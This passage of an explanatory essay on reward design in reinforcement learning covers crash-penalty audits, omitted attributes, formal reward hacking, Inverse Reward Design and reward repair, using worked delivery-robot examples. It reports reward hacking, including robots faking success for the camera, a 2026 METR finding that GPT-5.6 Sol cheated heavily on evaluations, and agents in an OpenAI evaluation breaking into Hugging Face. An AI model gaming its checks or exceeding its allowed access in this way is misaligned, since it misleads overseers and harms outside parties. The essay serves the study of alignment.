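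Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but under seven of the nine rewards, the crash had the higher return. This happens easily when a reward gives points for progress. If a car gets 1 point per kilometre on a 20-kilometre trip and loses 5 for a crash, crashing halfway returns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while staying parked returns 0.

The other two rewards passed this test, so Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. If a reward consists only of 1 point per kilometre and a penalty of C points per crash, driving and parking tie when the car drives C kilometres per crash, because the points it earns between crashes equal the penalty. A designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres per crash therefore needs a penalty of 500,000 points.

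All nine rewards ranked driving above parking even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, based on a rough estimate of the teenagers' crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The audit doesn't show that the trained cars crashed this often, because a car can also learn to avoid crashes in order to keep earning points for progress.

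One argument for a low penalty is that a car that drives badly at first will learn never to move if the penalty is high. Knox and colleagues answer that this is a learning problem, which the designer should solve by changing how the car is trained. She can begin with a policy that already drives tolerably, or with a small penalty, as long as she raises it to its true value as the car improves.

Researchers often choose the penalty by watching the agent. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the car behaved satisfactorily. A reward chosen this way fits one algorithm after a certain amount of training, so longer training may produce behaviour that the researchers never saw while adjusting it. Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after watching the agent if the change is to a separate shaping reward, or if the designer has learned something from the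 behaviour about what she wants.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward with no term for passenger comfort gives a smooth ride and a jerky one the same return. Knox and colleagues quote Dario Amodei and others as saying that leaving something out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. They recommend listing everyone the system affects and checking whether the reward reflects what matters to them. The list may also reveal double counting. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both include damage to the car. The designer should split the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and repairs, and then count the repairs once.

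The harm from leaving something out of the reward depends on what the agent can gain by sacrificing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model where a person values several attributes of the world and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's reward includes only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps increasing that reward as far as the resources allow.

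Suppose the delivery robot can carry x extra parcels an hour by driving faster on the pavement, which lowers pedestrians' comfort by x². The owner's utility is 4 points per extra parcel plus the change in comfort, but her reward counts only parcels:

| Extra parcels x | Change in comfort | Reward | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −9 | 3 | 3 |
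| 4 | −16 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −100 | 10 | −60 |

The reward and the owner's utility rise together up to two parcels. If she tested a robot too slow to get past two, she would conclude that the reward works, and would discover her mistake when she used a faster one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a loss is unavoidable under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact for every u. This typically holds when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility or requires giving up more. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, an agent that fully maximises any continuous reward that increases in the attributes it includes eventually pushes the person's utility to that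 level or below.

Both conditions matter in the example. If each extra parcel lowered comfort by only 3 points, the owner's utility would be 4x − 3x = x, and the omission would do no harm no matter how many parcels the robot carried. If a speed limiter limited the loss of comfort to 9 points, the robot would stop at three parcels, where her utility is still 3.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, totalling 16, and the designers reward only the first two. Optimisation can first raise the total to 20, with every score at 5, but the total then falls to about 14.1, with the rewarded scores at 7.07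 and the others at 0. The loss stops there because negative scores would also use up resources. The unlimited losses in the paper's theorem require attributes that can keep falling and free up resources as they fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the agent could keep every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any increase in reward also raises utility. The delivery robot would then carry no extra parcels, because each one reduces comfort somewhat, and the owner would miss out on a possible gain of 4 points. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve an attribute that nobody has listed.

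Alternatively, the owner could keep revising the reward. An extra parcel is worth 4 and reduces comfort by about 2x, so she can reward parcels until x reaches 2 and then stop the robot. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot doesn't reduce comfort needlessly, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and lets her change its reward. She must also notice that comfort is falling, but she may have left it out of the reward because she can't measure it.

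### When a higher score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a general test for whether a written reward can mislead an agent. Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its value under the written one. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

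An agent that moves from π′ to π then improves its score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns the sum of the rooms' values. The table shows two ways to simplify the true values, each with one safe and one unsafe case:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written values | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
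| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the first row, the designer has left out the kitchen. The omission is harmless there because the written reward creates ties but never reverses an order. If the robot may act at random, however, the written reward can reverse the order. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The written reward ranks the first policy higher, at 1 point to 0.9, although their true values are 1 and 1.9.

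Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite problem. If an agent can choose among all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) A policy's value is a weighted sum of its visits to states and actions, and small changes to a policy can shift those visits in every possible direction. Outside those two cases, some small shift therefore raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The result still holds if the agent can choose only among policies that score close to the maximum, or only among those that are nearly deterministic.

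If the list of policies is finite and the policies don't all visit the same states and actions equally often, every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value. The first and third rows of the table are examples.

The theorem is a limited guide to danger because it counts a reversal worth a hundredth of a point as much as a disaster, and it also counts reversals that no training run would come across. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes. A policy that solves climate change would have a low score and a high true value, but the agent is unlikely to find it. They suggest measuring how likely an optimiser is to reach the misordered policies, or ignoring small reversals, but leave both for later work.

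Pan and others built faulty rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five, in a 2022 study cited by Skalse and colleagues. In some cases the true return rose along with the faulty reward and then suddenly collapsed. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

If the policy does something odd, the owner can use a test from Knox and colleagues to check whether the reward is the cause. She takes the odd trajectory, edits out the unwanted part and compares the returns of the two versions. Under the faulty bonus for reaching the third point on the road, each loop back and forth earns a point of reward that the edited trip doesn't, so the fault is in the reward and better training would not fix it.

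### What the designer can see

Bowling and colleagues state a version of the reward hypothesis for a designer who is separate from the agent. In this version, both the preferences and the rewards concern sequences of the designer's own observations. The Markov Reward Theorem still applies because it works for sequences of any kind. Bowling and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows that two trajectories that look the same to the designer must earn the same reward, so an agent can gain as much by appearing to succeed as by succeeding.

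In one test environment, a robot has to water tomatoes but can step onto a square where all the tomatoes appear watered. A robot trained on what it sees goes to that square and leaves some tomatoes dry. Skalse and colleagues mention another robot that had to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

The delivery robot's owner faces this problem if she scores deliveries by photographs. Suppose careless driving takes six steps and crushes three parcels in ten, while careful driving takes eight steps and crushes none. An intact parcel is worth 10 to her, a crushed one is worth 0, and each step subtracts 1. Careful driving is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, and careless driving is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 on average. But the photograph shows only the outside of the box, so crushed parcels also score 10, and the robot earns 10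 − 6 = 4 for careless driving and 2 for careful driving.

She can correct the average without opening every parcel. If she opens one in ten at random and deducts 100 points for each crushed parcel she finds, careless driving earns

4 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 1

which is its true value. Dividing the loss by the chance of an inspection works for any inspection rate, provided the robot cannot predict which parcels she will open or interfere with the inspection. The price is noisier training, because a few large deductions replace many small ones.

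### Scoring and cheating in 2026

The same difficulty has affected tests of the most capable language models. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 by giving it software tasks. METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need and not the time the model runs. Using its standard set-up, METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. The result depended on how it scored those attempts:

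| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours |
| nothing (left out) | 71 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first row follows METR's usual rule. According to R&D World, leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, and the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and cheating is only part of the reason. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so estimates far above that would be unreliable even for a model that did not cheat.

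The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, and the scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of more than 20. A designer who trained a model with an automatic check that could not recognise cheating would in effect be using the scoring rule in the last row as her reward. METR's evaluation doesn't show which reward OpenAI used or why the model cheated.

Checks can also reject honest work. OpenAI's audits of coding tests in 2026 found many that reject correct programs. Using such tests in a reward slows learning and can also make a trick earn more than honest work. Suppose an honest approach solves 80% of the tasks, and a trick fools the tests 70% of the time. If the tests accept all correct programs, the honest approach earns more. If they reject a fifth of correct programs, the honest approach earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is less than the trick's 0.7.

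Unwanted behaviour during a test can also harm others outside it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A designer who tests an agent should therefore decide beforehand what it may do to earn its score, and then check both the score and how the agent earned it.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, accept that designers will make mistakes and change how the agent reads the reward. The agent treats the numbers as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume she was more likely to write a particular reward if, in the environments she had in mind, it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standard:

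P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent starts with a probability for each possible true reward and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the owner entered b = 10 while thinking of the original site, where this entry makes the robot cross the ice. The agent considers two possible true figures, 10 and 20. The ice is worth 5 if her figure is 10 and 3 if it is 20, and the road is worth 4 in both cases. Assume that β = 1, and that half the rewards she could have written send the robot over the ice and half along the road. The chance that she would write one that sends it over the ice is then 73% if her figure is 10 and 27% if it is 20. Starting from even odds, the agent now gives the lower figure a probability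 of 0.73. It has learned that her figure is probably below 15, but it learns nothing more from the specific number 10.

Suppose a new site has a patch of fresh concrete. The owner wasn't thinking of concrete, so her reward contains no penalty for it. The training site had no concrete, so she would be equally likely to write this reward whether the true penalty was 0 or 20, and reading the reward doesn't change the agent's uncertainty about concrete. A robot that took the reward literally would treat the missing penalty as 0 and drive across.

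Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps with a target, dirt and grass, and added lava only after the reward was fixed. Their agent entered the lava less often than one that maximised the written reward, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements per square. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training began to give different readings, and the agent went to the target that both detected. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types, since it could misclassify lava as the target.

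These results come from a narrow setting. The rewards were weighted sums of measured features, the designers' mistakes were simulated, and the method had to solve many planning problems for small maps. The method also can't recover a true reward that is missing from the set it considers. For example, if the measurements don't distinguish concrete from road, reasoning about the owner's intentions won't reveal that she minds concrete.

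Later work collects more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them, so she doesn't have to find one reward that works everywhere. It assumes that each reward depends only on her true reward and the environment she wrote it for. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments, choosing those where her next answer should reveal the most about what she wants. Such a system might have shown the owner the concrete before the robot reached it.

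### An agent that is unsure of its reward

Recognising its uncertainty about the reward helps the robot only if that uncertainty affects how it acts. Suppose crossing the concrete saves three steps, worth 3 points, and the robot gives a 10% chance to a true penalty of 20 and a 90% chance to no penalty. Crossing has an expected value of 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. It would do the same if it knew for certain that the penalty was 2. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix, averaging over possible rewards has the same effect as planning with their average.

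They therefore had the agent assume the worst of the plausible rewards. In the worst case, crossing earns 3 − 20 = −17, so the robot goes around. They tried choosing the worst reward once for a whole trajectory and choosing it separately at every step, and choosing it at every step was much more reliable. That method gives each state the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns to it, so the result is a more pessimistic Markov reward.

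A pessimistic agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Its behavior also depends on a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which candidate is the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be a better use of the uncertainty.

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, has made this the centre of a general proposal. Machines should pursue what people want, remain uncertain about what that is, and learn it from what people do. Uncertainty then gives the machine a reason to ask. If asking the owner costs the robot one point of delay, the choices at the concrete are:

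- go round: 0
- cross without asking: 1
- ask, and cross only if she doesn't mind: 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7

So the robot asks, even though it is an ordinary maximiser of expected reward. A robot certain of a penalty of 2 would never ask, because the answer could not change what it does. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants also has a reason to let her switch it off, since her reaching for the switch suggests that it is about to do something she doesn't want.

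The robot has an incentive to ask only while it is sufficiently unsure what the owner wants. In this example, it stops asking when it puts the chance of a penalty below 1/17, or about 6%. That is sensible if its probabilities are right. But if it started out nearly certain that nobody minds concrete, it crosses without asking and never finds out whether it was wrong. The owner's answers may also be wrong, or based on appearances, and a robot that relies on them will repeat the error. Under Russell's proposal, part of the designer's task therefore changes from choosing a reward to choosing which rewards the agent should consider possible and how it should interpret what people do.

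### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

One method trains an agent on the current reward, then collects preferences between the agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as an earlier system. A neural network learns g, a correction to the written reward, from these preferences, and the process repeats. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that overvalue something.

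They tested the method on four tasks with known faults. In one, a reward for the average speed of traffic led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance. In another, a reward for pandemic policy left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the agent kept restrictions high even when infections were low. The third was an insulin dispenser that saved money but harmed the patient, and the fourth was the tomato garden. By the end, the method had matched or beaten every alternative on all four tasks, usually with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and had improved on the reference policies. But when they trained an insulin agent on the repaired reward for longer than usual, its performance eventually fell, so the repaired reward still had faults that further optimisation could exploit.

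The comparisons came from a simulated judge that used the true reward, so they were based on which tomatoes were really wet. A person looking at the garden might have approved of the trick, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when appearances can fool the judge.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This makes the true and repaired rewards unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for those two policies. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the answers contain no errors.

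Comparisons of single trajectories can also miss a wrong exchange rate. Suppose the owner wrote b = 10 but her true figure is 20. Under both figures, a quick delivery ranks above a slow one and a slow one above a breakage. Her answers therefore agree with the written reward, the method leaves it almost unchanged, and the robot keeps taking the ice. She would expose the error if she judged the decision instead of the result, as the proof assumes, because she would then prefer the road even to an ice crossing that succeeded by luck. She would also expose it by calculating that b = 10 makes a one-in-four risk of breakage acceptable.

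### Whether the numbers or the form are at fault

Defenders of the expected-reward objective can reply that every failure in this section came from misspecifying the reward. The crash penalties were too low, pedestrians' comfort was missing, the photograph showed too little, and the tests accepted tricks. In each case, another reward of the same form would have been right. Knox and colleagues call the term "reward hacking" unfair, since the agent has only optimized the reward it was given. Bowling and colleagues' theorem supports the defenders because it guarantees that a suitable reward exists whenever the designer's preferences meet its conditions, though it doesn't guarantee that she will find it.

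The reply seems right about the cause of these failures, but the form of the objective still affects how much harm a mistake does. With comfort missing from the reward, a robot that maximises parcels carries ten and leaves the owner with a utility of −60. Skalse and colleagues mention an alternative, the quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of a set of ordinary plans. If ordinary plans range evenly from no extra parcels to four, and the robot picks from the top tenth by the same faulty reward, it carries between 3.6 and 4 parcels and the owner's utility stays between 0 and 1.44. If the reward were correct, however, a quantiliser would give up most of the benefit of maximising. A designer who foresees the problem can instead cap the reward at two parcels, but the quantiliser helps even a designer who has not foreseen it.

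Some preferences can't be expressed by any reward on the given states. The results of her repairs can help a designer who keeps finding faults tell whether hers are among them. When the robot's owner adds a penalty for lost comfort, her other answers still hold, so the numbers were at fault. The spare-part designer could lower the reward for parcel B to 0, so that delivering both parcels earns 1 point, as she wants, but a robot with only parcel B would then earn nothing for delivering it. Every change to her two numbers that corrects one answer makes another wrong, so she should stop adjusting them and add a record of past deliveries to the state.
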